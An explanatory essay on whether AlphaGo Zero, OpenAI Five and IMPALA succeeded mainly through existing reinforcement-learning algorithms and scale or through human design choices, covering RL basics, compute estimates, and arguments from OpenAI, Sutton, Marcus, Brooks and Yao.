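# Did AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and IMPALA really use standard algorithms?

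## The three systems and the learning methods behind them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. Between 2017 and 2019, DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, presented three RL systems that people often cite together. AlphaGo Zero played the board game Go, OpenAI Five played the team video game Dota 2, and IMPALA learned dozens of smaller video-game tasks with a single neural network. A common view is that the three systems prove that old RL algorithms work very well with enough computing power. Critics of this view credit much of the success to what the teams designed for each system. The dispute depends partly on what counts as "the algorithm", so it helps to start with a very small one.

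### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes RL as a class of methods for sequential decision making: an *agent* acts on an *environment*, gets an observation back, and uses it to choose the next action. Take a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with an exit to the right of C. The agent can step left or right, and a left step from A just hits the wall. Stepping through the exit pays a *reward* of 1 and ends the episode. Every other step pays nothing. The *state* is a complete description of the situation, here simply the square where the agent stands. (In Dota 2 much of the state is hidden from each team, and the agent has to act on a partial observation.)

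The agent tries to maximize its *return*, the total reward over the episode. Most methods multiply each reward by a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. An agent that walks straight out from A gets its reward on the third step, so with γ = 0.9 that reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 at the start. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field's key concepts, gives an intuitive reason for discounting (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one (an endless sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge). γ also determines how far ahead the agent effectively plans. OpenAI Five acted about every 0.133 seconds, so at γ = 0.9 it would have given little weight to anything beyond the next second or two. Its developers used values such as 0.9993, which extend the horizon to about three minutes.

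A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, usually a probability for each action in each state. The corridor agent starts by flipping a coin in every square. The *value function* gives the return it can expect from each square if it keeps to that policy, which is about 0.429 in A, 0.524 in B and 0.736 in C. These values must be consistent with each other. For example, the value of B is half of 0.9 × 0.429 plus half of 0.9 × 0.736, because the agent moves to A or C with equal chance and receives no reward on the way.

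A *policy-gradient* method improves the policy by adjusting it directly. Suppose one number θ sets the chance of stepping right from B through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 means 50%. After each action, the method shifts θ to make that action more likely, in proportion to the return that followed. A right step from B brings an average return of 0.9 × 0.736 = 0.662, and a left step 0.9 × 0.429 = 0.386. With a step size of 1, a right step raises the chance of going right from 50% to 58%. A left step lowers it to 45%, because the method reinforces any action followed by a positive return. Over many tries, the chance of going right increases, but it fluctuates along the way.

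*Actor-critic* methods remove most of the noise. They learn a value function (the critic) alongside the policy (the actor) and subtract the critic's estimate for the current state from the return. The result is the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse the action turned out than expected. In B the right step has an advantage of 0.662 − 0.524 = +0.138 and the left step −0.138. Now either action raises the chance of going right to 51.7%, because the right step did better than expected and the left step did worse. The average change in θ is the same as before. The critic learns by moving its estimate for each square towards the observed reward plus the discounted value of the next square, so the agent can learn long before the episode ends.

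A formula like this, which turns experience into changes to a network's parameters, is called a *learning rule*. Actor-critic rules predate 2017. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists examples that include papers from 2000 by Konda and Tsitsiklis and by Sutton and colleagues.

In games with an opponent, the return also depends on who the opponent is, so training needs a source of opponents. In *self-play*, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. This requires no human games, and the opponent gets stronger as the agent does. Earlier researchers had warned that such training might oscillate, or that the agent might forget what it had learned. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

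### AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and IMPALA

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a board to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. On 18 October 2017, DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and learned only by self-play (Silver and Hassabis, *AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). The accompanying *Nature* paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), reports that after 72 hours of training AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the same version of AlphaGo Lee that had played Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

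The 100–0 score came from the shorter of two training runs. In the longer one, the team trained a network twice as deep for 40 days and 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero played neither match against a human, so the evidence that it was superhuman is indirect and rests on its wins over programs that had beaten humans. This is a minor weakness because the margins were so wide.

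AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before every move, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a look-ahead that grows a tree of possible continuations, runs 1,600 simulations using the network. Training then pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. Because of the look-ahead, nearly all of the computation went into producing good games. In the three-day run AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At around 150 moves a game, that is about 1.2 trillion evaluations by the network, compared with roughly 1.4 billion positions in its training batches.

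Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other in real time. Each player controls one character, a *hero*, and a team wins by destroying a structure in the enemy's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, in which OpenAI Five makes about 20,000 decisions, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, the first time an AI system had beaten world champions at an esport. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

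Beating one team once does not show that a program can cope with everything human players might try, so OpenAI opened the system to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it, 42 times in all. People abandoned 3,140 of the games that OpenAI counted as wins, some of them right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%.

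OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, including restarts. Its network had about 159 million parameters and was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic variant from 2017 that limits how far each update moves the policy. OpenAI reported in 2019 that the system had gained about 45,000 years of Dota experience through self-play, or 250 years for every day of training.

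In *IMPALA* (2018), Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues at DeepMind wanted one agent with one set of network weights to master many tasks at once. They split the work between *actors*, processes that play the games and send back what happened, and a *learner* that updates the network. The actors' copy of the policy is always slightly out of date, so the team added a correction for that lag, called V-trace, to an actor-critic learning rule. IMPALA does not use self-play, and any opponents in its tasks are scripted bots.

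The team trained one such agent on DMLab-30, a set of thirty first-person tasks in DeepMind's 3D environment that range from mazes to laser tag, and a separate one on 57 Atari console games. They scored both on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference player. On DMLab-30, they capped each task's score at 100% and then averaged the scores. IMPALA reached 49.4%, while A3C, an actor-critic system from 2016, reached 23.8% with the same type of deep network. On Atari, IMPALA's median score was 59.7%, so it scored well below the human reference on at least half of the games. These results come from multi-task benchmarks, and IMPALA did not beat any human champions.

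The single agent also had mixed results against specialists. On DMLab-30 it outscored thirty IMPALA agents each trained on one task (49.4% against 44.5%), which the team took as a sign that skills carried over between tasks. Part of that gap came from automatic tuning of the training settings, which the specialists did not get. Without it the single agent scored 46.5%. On Atari the specialists scored far higher, with a mean of 957.6% against 176.9%.

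IMPALA achieved its scale through speed, processing 250,000 game frames a second with 500 processors and one graphics chip, over 30 times the rate of A3C on a single machine. It reached that rate with a small network. The deeper network that got the best scores processed 30,000 frames a second with one learner chip and 210,000 with eight. The Atari agent trained on 11.4 billion frames, 200 million for each game. Because the team trained a population of 24 agents to tune the settings, the whole experiment may have used up to 24 times as many.

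### Petaflop/s-days and the "AI and Compute" chart

Games, frames and years of play are hard to compare across systems, so the usual common measure is the *petaflop/s-day*. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a full day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Like the kilowatt-hour, it is a rate multiplied by a time, so ten petaflop/s for one day equals one petaflop/s for ten days.

OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (16 May 2018) charted well-known training runs since 2012 in petaflop/s-days, starting with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that its developers trained on two graphics chips for five to six days. OpenAI multiplied the chips' theoretical speed by the training time, assumed they ran at a third of that speed, and got 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Counting the network's additions and multiplications directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI claims accuracy only within a factor of two to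 three.

OpenAI gave the chart the heading *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* and the words "300,000x increase in compute". The fitted line doubled every 3.4 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have produced only a sevenfold rise over the same period. AlphaGo Zero was at the top end, at around 1,800 petaflop/s-days according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*, which is consistent with 300,000 times AlexNet's compute. Within two months, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) summarized the whole trend as a comparison of these two systems. AlphaGo Zero, which its makers had presented as a triumph of learning without human data, had become the symbol of growing compute.

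OpenAI Five began training after the post came out, and the only Dota bot on the chart is an earlier OpenAI one that played one-on-one. Berner and colleagues later put OpenAI Five at 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, less than half the figure for AlphaGo Zero, although the gap is within the chart's margin of error. IMPALA is not on the chart, and its developers reported frames and hardware instead of petaflop/s-days.

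The chart measures only compute. OpenAI named algorithmic innovation and data as the other two drivers of progress, and said it chose compute because it is unusually easy to quantify. OpenAI also listed important results that needed very little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind later language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. It attributed part of the growth after 2016 to methods that let researchers use more chips in parallel, such as very large batches and *expert iteration*, in which a search finds better moves and a network learns to imitate them. AlphaGo Zero works this way. If OpenAI is right, AlphaGo Zero's compute and method are hard to separate, because the method made it possible to use so much compute effectively.

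Silver and Hassabis credited AlphaGo Zero's power and efficiency above all to a change of algorithm, whereas the OpenAI team had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms for Dota 2 and wrote afterwards that the fundamental improvement they had needed was scale. Testing either explanation requires identifying which parts of each system already existed when its team began, and which parts were responsible for its performance.

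## The case that existing algorithms and more compute were enough

OpenAI Five is the best evidence for this view, because its developers had expected to need something new. They worried about the length of a Dota 2 game. If the only reward comes for winning, the learning rule must assign credit among about 20,000 decisions, most of which hardly affect the result. Suppose a good decision in minute ten raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. Each game is either a win or a loss, so its result has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, 500 times the size of the effect. Averaging over more games reduces this noise by the square root of their number, so it takes 250,000 games just to bring the noise down to the size of the effect.

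One way to handle long games is to make fewer decisions. In *hierarchical* RL, a high-level policy chooses a goal or skill that lasts for many steps, and low-level policies carry it out. A high-level policy that chose once a minute would make 45 decisions in a game instead of 20,000. In the spring of 2018, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, still hoped for this, saying in a talk that a hierarchical approach had not yet succeeded but would be very helpful (Hart 2018, *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

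The alternative is to play more games. Sutskever was enthusiastic about this too, describing self-play in the same talk as "converting compute into data". OpenAI Five took this approach, accumulating 45,000 years of experience, equivalent to about half a billion 45-minute games.

### What surprised OpenAI

Hart posted the transcript on 19 April 2018. Four days later, OpenAI had a version of OpenAI Five without hierarchy that could beat its best hand-written Dota program. In its 25 June announcement, OpenAI (2018) wrote that RL researchers, itself included, had generally believed that long horizons would require fundamentally new advances. It said its results suggested that "we haven't been giving today's algorithms enough credit", at least at sufficient scale and with "a reasonable way of exploring".

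OpenAI illustrated the point with the *half-life* of a reward, the delay after which the reward counts for half as much. In the 2017 paper that introduced PPO, the longest half-life was half a second. While OpenAI Five trained, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. This lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to five minutes, 600 times the longest in the PPO paper. Researchers had expected a change like this to make the training signal too noisy to learn from.

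OpenAI Five's training worked even though each correction reached back through the network's memory over only 16 decisions, about two seconds of play. The critic makes up for this short span, because once it has learned that a team with more gold tends to win, a decision that brings in gold gets credit right away. OpenAI had not known that this mechanism would work over games this long.

OpenAI's surprise is some evidence for this case, because it had picked Dota 2 as a game that seemed out of reach of existing methods and hoped it would force the team to invent better ones. But the surprise was specifically about whether long games require hierarchy. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also calls it surprising that neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, used hierarchical RL. It then credits "novel actor-critic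 algorithms" alongside scale and self-play.

The word "novel" mostly reflects how new PPO was, though it seems to contradict OpenAI's account. OpenAI had invented PPO itself about a year before it began training OpenAI Five. It is fair to call such an algorithm "existing" but an exaggeration to call it "old", although the actor-critic family it belongs to goes back decades.

### A strong claim and a careful one

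Some of OpenAI's leaders stated this conclusion strongly in 2018. On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman, then a co-chairman of OpenAI, wrote that deep RL can solve extremely hard problems whenever there is enough compute and a really good simulated environment (Altman, in *Reinforcement Learning Progress*). Gershgorn (2018), in *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, quotes Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, as saying that the AI will learn "given enough time" as long as it can explore, and that "We just kept waiting for the magic to run out." In September, Brockman (2018) attributed OpenAI's recent results to "simple ideas coupled with large amounts of computation" in the abstract of his keynote *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*.

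Sutskever made the same argument that year at an NVIDIA conference, where he said of OpenAI's approach to Dota 2, "We used large scale RL." Martin reports in *Reinforcement Learning ‘Really Works’ for AI Against Pro Gamers, OpenAI Trailblazer Says* that Sutskever compared doubts about scale to those of American engineers who thought a 200-ton rocket was too large to build until the Russians built one.

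Read literally, this means that only compute and a simulator were missing. But accepting OpenAI's sentence about "today's algorithms" with its conditions also means accepting a good deal of hand design. Altman mentioned in passing that OpenAI had designed the reward functions, "of course", and OpenAI's announcement has a section on what it meant by exploring. Besides self-play, that section covers rewards for kills and gold, random changes to the heroes' strength, a penalty for heroes who strayed from their assigned part of the map, and item purchases that followed fixed scripts. The list includes almost everything that critics later pointed to.

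Stated carefully, the claim covers only the learning rule. In its 2019 retrospective on OpenAI Five, OpenAI named scale as the improvement it had needed and wrote that achieving and using that scale "was the bulk of our research effort". So the learning rule already existed, and most of the work went into running it at a scale nobody had tried before.

That matches what Szymon Sidor of OpenAI had said earlier in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), a podcast about the one-on-one Dota bot. He said that scaling up algorithms the team had already implemented was usually the fastest way to improve, and estimated that the machine-learning science took perhaps a few person-weeks. A colleague had spent about three months writing a bot by hand, and another engineer then took a week or two to build an RL bot that beat it.

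Sidor also thought the field spent too little effort on finding the limits of its existing methods. His example came from image recognition, where people had long believed that training in parallel required small batches. Researchers at Facebook fixed the bugs in their code and found that much larger batches worked, which made training much faster. Work like this produces no new algorithm, but extra chips are useless without it, so progress is not quite a matter of just adding compute. Brockman said in the same podcast that some of the one-on-one bot's gains came from training the same experiment for longer, but many came from a new idea, a tweak or the removal of a component.

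The strongest evidence for scale is OpenAI Five's improvement at Dota 2. It lost to professional players at The International, the game's annual championship, in August 2018, then beat the world champions in April 2019. The new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute.

This was not a controlled experiment, though. Over the same period the amount of play rose only 4.5-fold, from about 10,000 to 45,000 years, so each year of play used nearly twice as much compute, probably because the network had grown. The team also changed the agent's inputs, rewards or architecture about every two weeks during training. Compute was probably the largest change, but OpenAI's figures are not enough to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

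OpenAI's final paper is more measured. Berner and colleagues wrote that OpenAI Five "leveraged existing reinforcement learning techniques" and called scaling them the key ingredient. But they also wrote that they had chosen many details, some of them large, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations (experiments that remove one component to measure its contribution). This makes it hard to know which details were unnecessary.

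They also reported that they had considered other policy-gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies early in the project, and that PPO was the first to show progress. So the claim cannot be that any existing algorithm would have worked. Q-learning, which estimates the value of every action and then picks the best one, is older than PPO but has a weaker record at this scale. In *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, an RL researcher who works mainly on such methods asks whether anyone knows of a real-world success of one-step Q-learning on a scale comparable to AlphaGo or language models. Choosing the right existing algorithm to scale is a contribution in itself.

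Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team, made a similar concession in an interview around 2021, excerpted by the pseudonymous AI writer gwern. He said people had thought contemporary RL had no chance of solving Dota 2, and that how well existing methods worked at the right scale was a big surprise. Asked how much of the project had moved machine learning forward, he said it had involved a decent amount of Dota-specific work, more than was optimal.

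### What each team said was new

Of the three teams, only OpenAI said that existing methods had been enough. Silver and colleagues presented AlphaGo Zero in *Nature* as a new algorithm, and on DeepMind's website Silver and Hassabis called it "a novel form of reinforcement learning", referring to the loop between network and search. They also listed several simplifications, such as dropping hand-made input features and merging two networks into one.

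Silver and Hassabis presented AlphaGo Zero as needing less compute than earlier versions. Their chart runs from 176 graphics chips for AlphaGo Fan, the earliest version, down to four of Google's own chips for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's chart from the following year puts AlphaGo Zero near the top. Both are correct, because DeepMind counted the chips used to play a match and OpenAI counted the operations used in training.

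IMPALA is an intermediate case. Espeholt and colleagues kept the actor-critic rule but called V-trace, their addition to it, novel. The attempt to use more compute created the problem that V-trace solved. IMPALA supports the careful claim that scaling takes research, but it fits badly with the idea that nobody had to change the algorithm.

Each team had some incentive to describe its work the way it did. A new algorithm strengthens a paper in *Nature*, and OpenAI had published its chart of growing compute only six weeks before it announced OpenAI Five. The teams' descriptions are therefore a starting point, and choosing between them requires looking at the mechanisms and experiments.

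Readers soon began to group the systems together. In a forum comment on the June 2018 announcement, gwern called OpenAI Five "incredibly simple" and noted that it had no tree search, model of the environment, hierarchy or imitation of humans. gwern added that "brute force with a simulator can take us quite a ways", and drew a comparison to Ape-X, a DeepMind system that trained Q-learning with many parallel actors. The comment also compared OpenAI's training setup to IMPALA's, and the speed of the gains to AlphaGo's. A year later, in *Doing More with More*, a talk on large-scale RL, Stooke (2019) cited both Go and the shooter game Quake III as achievements of large-scale compute.

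The grouping is partly right, because each system won by training on far more experience than any person could get. But they used the compute differently. The blog post *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) points out that AlphaGo Zero explores possible continuations in depth before it moves, while OpenAI Five has to store everything it needs for a long plan in the network itself. Gwern's list of missing parts begins with tree search, which AlphaGo Zero depends on.

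### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The most influential general statement of this view is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, whose work in 2000 helped establish policy-gradient methods, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". He wrote that building researchers' own knowledge into a system helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a more general method overtakes the system as computing gets cheaper. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

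Sutton's essay contrasted methods that rely on human knowledge with methods that rely on computation. A new algorithm can belong to the second kind, so his argument does not imply that old algorithms suffice, though people often cite it that way. AlphaGo Zero fits his lesson very well, even though its algorithm was new, because it dropped human games and hand-made features and combined search with learning. OpenAI Five is a mixed case. Before the 2019 match, Brockman could fairly say in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that OpenAI had not coded in how to play Dota, but the system's reward for killing an enemy hero and its scripted shopping list both relied on human knowledge of the game.

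Sutton did not discuss OpenAI Five or IMPALA. His evidence is a series of historical cases that he chose himself, with no measurements, and he did not specify how long "the long run" is. Still, his essay clearly suggests that the hand-made parts of the Dota 2 system were a short-term aid, and that a version without them would eventually do as well or better given enough compute.

### What the view predicts

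Sutskever defended a version of this expectation as late as November 2025, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that anything you can do with a value function you can do without one, "just more slowly". This is plausible because in the corridor the critic removed only noise, which more samples can also remove. If hand-made rewards are a similar kind of help, removing them should slow learning but not prevent it.

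By then he had become more reserved about scale. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, with research now taking over again, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He was talking about language models, but his dates place all three game systems in the age of research, which is odd if they mainly demonstrated scale.

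An agent that learns more slowly can in practice never reach the same skill. When OpenAI rewarded its one-on-one bot only for winning or losing, the bot learned about ten times more slowly and stopped well short of the best version. If the same factor held for the five-player game, OpenAI Five would have needed some 7,700 petaflop/s-days, more than four times as much as AlphaGo Zero, and its ten months of training would have become more than eight years on the same hardware. A defender of the strong claim can always respond to a failed run by asking for a longer one, so a useful test has to look at the learning curve. The claim is still tenable if skill is rising when the money runs out, but if skill has levelled off, the missing part was doing something that compute did not replace.

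OpenAI's attempt to add heroes to OpenAI Five left open whether more compute alone would have been enough. Going from 5 to 18 heroes hardly slowed training, and the team expected the same beyond that. With up to 25 heroes, OpenAI Five's play with the new ones reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players within several weeks, but was improving too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI did not have time to find out why. It suspected too small a network, poor matchmaking or too little training, and only the last of these is purely a matter of compute.

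If this view is right, the same methods should also work in other games without much new design. OpenAI's own first example was in robotics. It used Rapid, the training system behind OpenAI Five, to teach a robot hand to turn a block, training entirely in simulation. But Altman's condition was a really good simulator, which is hard to build for most physical tasks. OpenAI later disbanded its robotics team, and Zaremba explained that progress came wherever the team had access to data, which robotics lacked.

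## The case that human design did much of the work

Altman's account requires a really good simulator, so even on his account someone has to build more than a learning rule. Critics of the compute explanation go much further, listing what engineers put into these systems before training and arguing that those choices explain much of the systems' success.

### Marcus's objection to "without human knowledge"

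Silver and colleagues claimed in the title of their *Nature* paper that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go "without human knowledge", and wrote that it had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called these claims overstated. He described the abilities of any person or program as a product of built-in algorithms, built-in formats for representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have no built-in formats or knowledge, and its algorithms would shrink to something like a rule for adjusting weights in response to reward, with experience supplying the rest. This is very close to the strong claim about compute, that a learning rule and a huge amount of play are enough.

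Marcus argued that AlphaGo Zero relied heavily on human design. DeepMind's programmers wrote its Monte Carlo tree search, so the program never had to learn how to search. They also gave the network *convolutional* layers, which apply the same small filter at every point on the board, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognizable anywhere. A 3×3 filter has nine weights, while a layer that separately connected each of the board's 361 points to 361 outputs would have 130,321 weights and would have to learn the same pattern again in every location.

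The programmers exploited the symmetry of Go as well. Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position, and AlphaGo Zero had a special sampling step that used this symmetry. DeepMind left the step out when it applied the successor program, AlphaZero, to chess, which lacks the symmetry. Marcus counts this choice as human knowledge, since someone had to know which game the step suited. The programmers also supplied the rules of Go and the layout of the board. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fair comparisons between AI and human players, adds that people can learn both the rules of a game and the idea of tree search, while AlphaGo Zero can learn neither.

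Marcus also cited the team's expertise. Ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the original AlphaGo, and one, Fan Hui, was a European Go champion. This is weaker evidence, because an author's expertise matters only if some of it ended up in the program.

His most interesting argument compares AlphaGo Zero with an earlier DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games. The Atari program had no built-in rules, no tree search, no game-specific data augmentation, and no game-specific representation beyond the screen, the score and the joystick moves. Marcus thought it plausible that this program could not have reached top strength at Go. If so, some of AlphaGo Zero's strength must have come from its extra structure. He also suspected, without offering evidence, that DeepMind had tried the Atari program on Go and not reported the failure. The Atari program also involved some human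 design. *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (2022), a survey, notes that its developers turned the screen to greyscale and stacked consecutive frames to make learning easier. They did the same for every game, though, so Marcus's contrast mostly holds.

The usual reply is that tree search and convolution are general methods that contain no knowledge of Go. Marcus's scheme supports this reply more than he acknowledged. He classed tree search as a mixture of algorithm and format, the board and rules as format, and only the symmetry step, in part, as knowledge. If "human knowledge" means what Go players know about good moves, the paper's title is nearly accurate, and "tabula rasa" is more misleading.

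AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also learned a lot that nobody had taught them. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, AlphaGo Zero learned *joseki*, the standard sequences of corner play, in a progression that reminds human players of their own. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested its chess-playing successor more systematically and found that many human chess concepts could be predicted from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero was trained without human games.

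Sutton made the general version of this reply in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He recalled that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods" because these methods rely on general principles instead of human knowledge. He thought the weak methods had "totally won".

Marcus expected AlphaZero's machinery to work for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and to be less effective on tasks less like these. He pointed out that DeepMind had used different machinery for Atari. DeepMind later weakened this objection with MuZero, which learns its own model of a game and plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. But programmers still wrote MuZero's tree search, and neither OpenAI Five nor IMPALA uses tree search.

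Marcus thought it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He said he had a weaker case that building in the right structure makes systems better, because nobody had systematically searched for the structure that helps across many kinds of problem.

Marcus's list is also little help in judging whether the method was new. By his own account, nearly every Go program of the previous decade had used Monte Carlo tree search, and he traced convolution to a 1989 paper by Yann LeCun. Someone who thinks AlphaGo Zero combined existing parts can accept everything on the list. His argument is a problem only for people who think the learning rule and compute alone explain the program's success.

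### Brooks on where the human effort goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton's essay in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argued that switching from hand-coded knowledge to learning only moves the human effort elsewhere, since someone still has to design the network, choose the training regime, and collect and label the data. He called it "sleight of hand" to ignore this work and say that AI succeeds without humans in the loop.

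One of Brooks's examples is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for self-driving cars misread as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A team could teach the network about color by collecting a vast set of labelled images, but Brooks thought this would build in knowledge just as much as programming a color-processing stage would. He also thought a network without convolution, which had to learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere in an image, would need many orders of magnitude more computation. His alternative lesson was to count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, money and energy.

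Brooks did not discuss AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five or IMPALA, but by his accounting the resources used for OpenAI Five would include the months its engineers spent on scaling as well as the compute.

The best response is that moving the design effort elsewhere can reduce it. OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot, for example, took less time to build with RL than by hand. A team can also reuse the work, as OpenAI did when it trained its robot hand with the system behind OpenAI Five. But the comparison of the one-on-one bots leaves out compute and the time OpenAI had already spent on its training software, so it does not show which approach took fewer resources in total.

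A good test for built-in structure, proposed by a commenter on Brooks's post, is whether it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does fairly well. Marcus noted that Go patterns do not carry over perfectly near the edges of the board, but a network with many layers can learn these exceptions. OpenAI Five's scripted item purchases do worse, because the program cannot find a better order of purchases if one exists.

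Sutton has moved closer to Brooks's view. He told Patel that gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, finds a solution to the problems the network is trained on, but nothing in it favors solutions that also work on new problems. When a network generalizes well, he said, "The researchers did it."

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks also softened his position. He granted that speech recognition and image labelling had improved radically because researchers left as much as possible to learning and discarded hand-built models of phonemes and of the edges of objects. He still insisted that people choose the two "ends" of end-to-end learning. Speech recognition programs, for example, usually receive sound that other software has cut into frames of perhaps 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands, using techniques that go back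 to telephone engineering.

### Interfaces, and the draft as an example

OpenAI Five receives thousands of numbers from the game's programming interface instead of looking at the screen. These numbers describe every unit its team can see, including teammates. The five copies of the network have no channel for sending messages, but each can use these numbers to work out what the others are doing. For example, if a teammate's mana (the resource that pays for spells) drops and one of its spells starts to recharge, it has just cast that spell. This makes their teamwork less surprising than it looks to a human player, who has to watch the screen.

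The restricted hero pool also simplified the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before a Dota 2 match. Professionals regard the draft as an important part of the game. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five, few enough for a program to estimate the win rate of every line-up in advance and then always pick the hero that leaves its team least exploitable. With all 117 heroes there would be about 22 quadrillion line-ups. At a million line-ups a second, a computer would take about 700 years to get through them, compared with five seconds for the 17-hero pool. For the full game, OpenAI would have needed a learned method of drafting, which is probably achievable, but the match against OG did not test it.

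Still, neither the observations nor the draft explains how PPO worked on such long games, which had surprised OpenAI. Shaped rewards partly explain this, because they give the agent feedback long before the game ends.

Defenders of the compute explanation reply that choosing an interface defines the problem rather than solving it. A team may reasonably study Dota strategy without also studying the separate problem of reading pixels. The 17-hero limit also applied to both sides, so OG lost under the same rules.

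The reply is weaker where the designers' choices also make learning easier. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024), a paper mainly about robotics, argues that popular RL benchmarks include task-specific choices of observations, actions and rewards that help ordinary algorithms perform reasonably. It recommends testing algorithms without this help, because otherwise each new problem will need its own design work. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025), which applies RL to power grids, reports a consensus that environment design affects training performance, but calls the subject underexplored. Beating an opponent is good evidence that an algorithm solved the problem as its designers posed it, but much weaker evidence that it will solve the next problem without similar design work.

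### Yao on environments and priors

Shunyu Yao, who built early language-model agents, took this argument further in a 2025 post, *The Second Half*. He divided RL into the algorithm, the environment, and *priors*, meaning the knowledge an agent has before it starts learning the task. He wrote that researchers had concentrated on algorithms, although an algorithm's performance often depends heavily on the environment used to develop and test it.

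Yao's example was OpenAI, which had planned to turn as many digital tasks as possible into RL environments and solve them with good algorithms. This worked for Dota and the robot hand, but it did not come close to working for web browsing or general computer use, and an agent trained in one domain could not transfer its skill to another. He concluded that the agents lacked a prior, which OpenAI later got by training language models on large amounts of text. Once researchers had that prior and let the agent reason in words before acting, he wrote, the RL algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

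Yao therefore partly agrees with both sides. Like OpenAI in 2018, he thinks the algorithm did not need to be new, but he denies that an existing algorithm, compute and a simulator are enough for general ability. OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero fit his view, since both began without such a prior and mastered one game each. IMPALA fits slightly less well, because skills seemed to carry over between its DMLab-30 tasks, although the agent had trained on all of them and they share one 3D environment.

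His remark about the trivial algorithm applies to models that have already learned from text, so it does little to explain how the three game systems succeeded without that training. The prior also doesn't completely replace learning. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PriorZero* that a language model's fixed knowledge cannot adapt directly to how a particular long task unfolds, and that an agent that simply follows it will explore too little. Sutton objects more broadly. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle but always has been in practice, because researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better.

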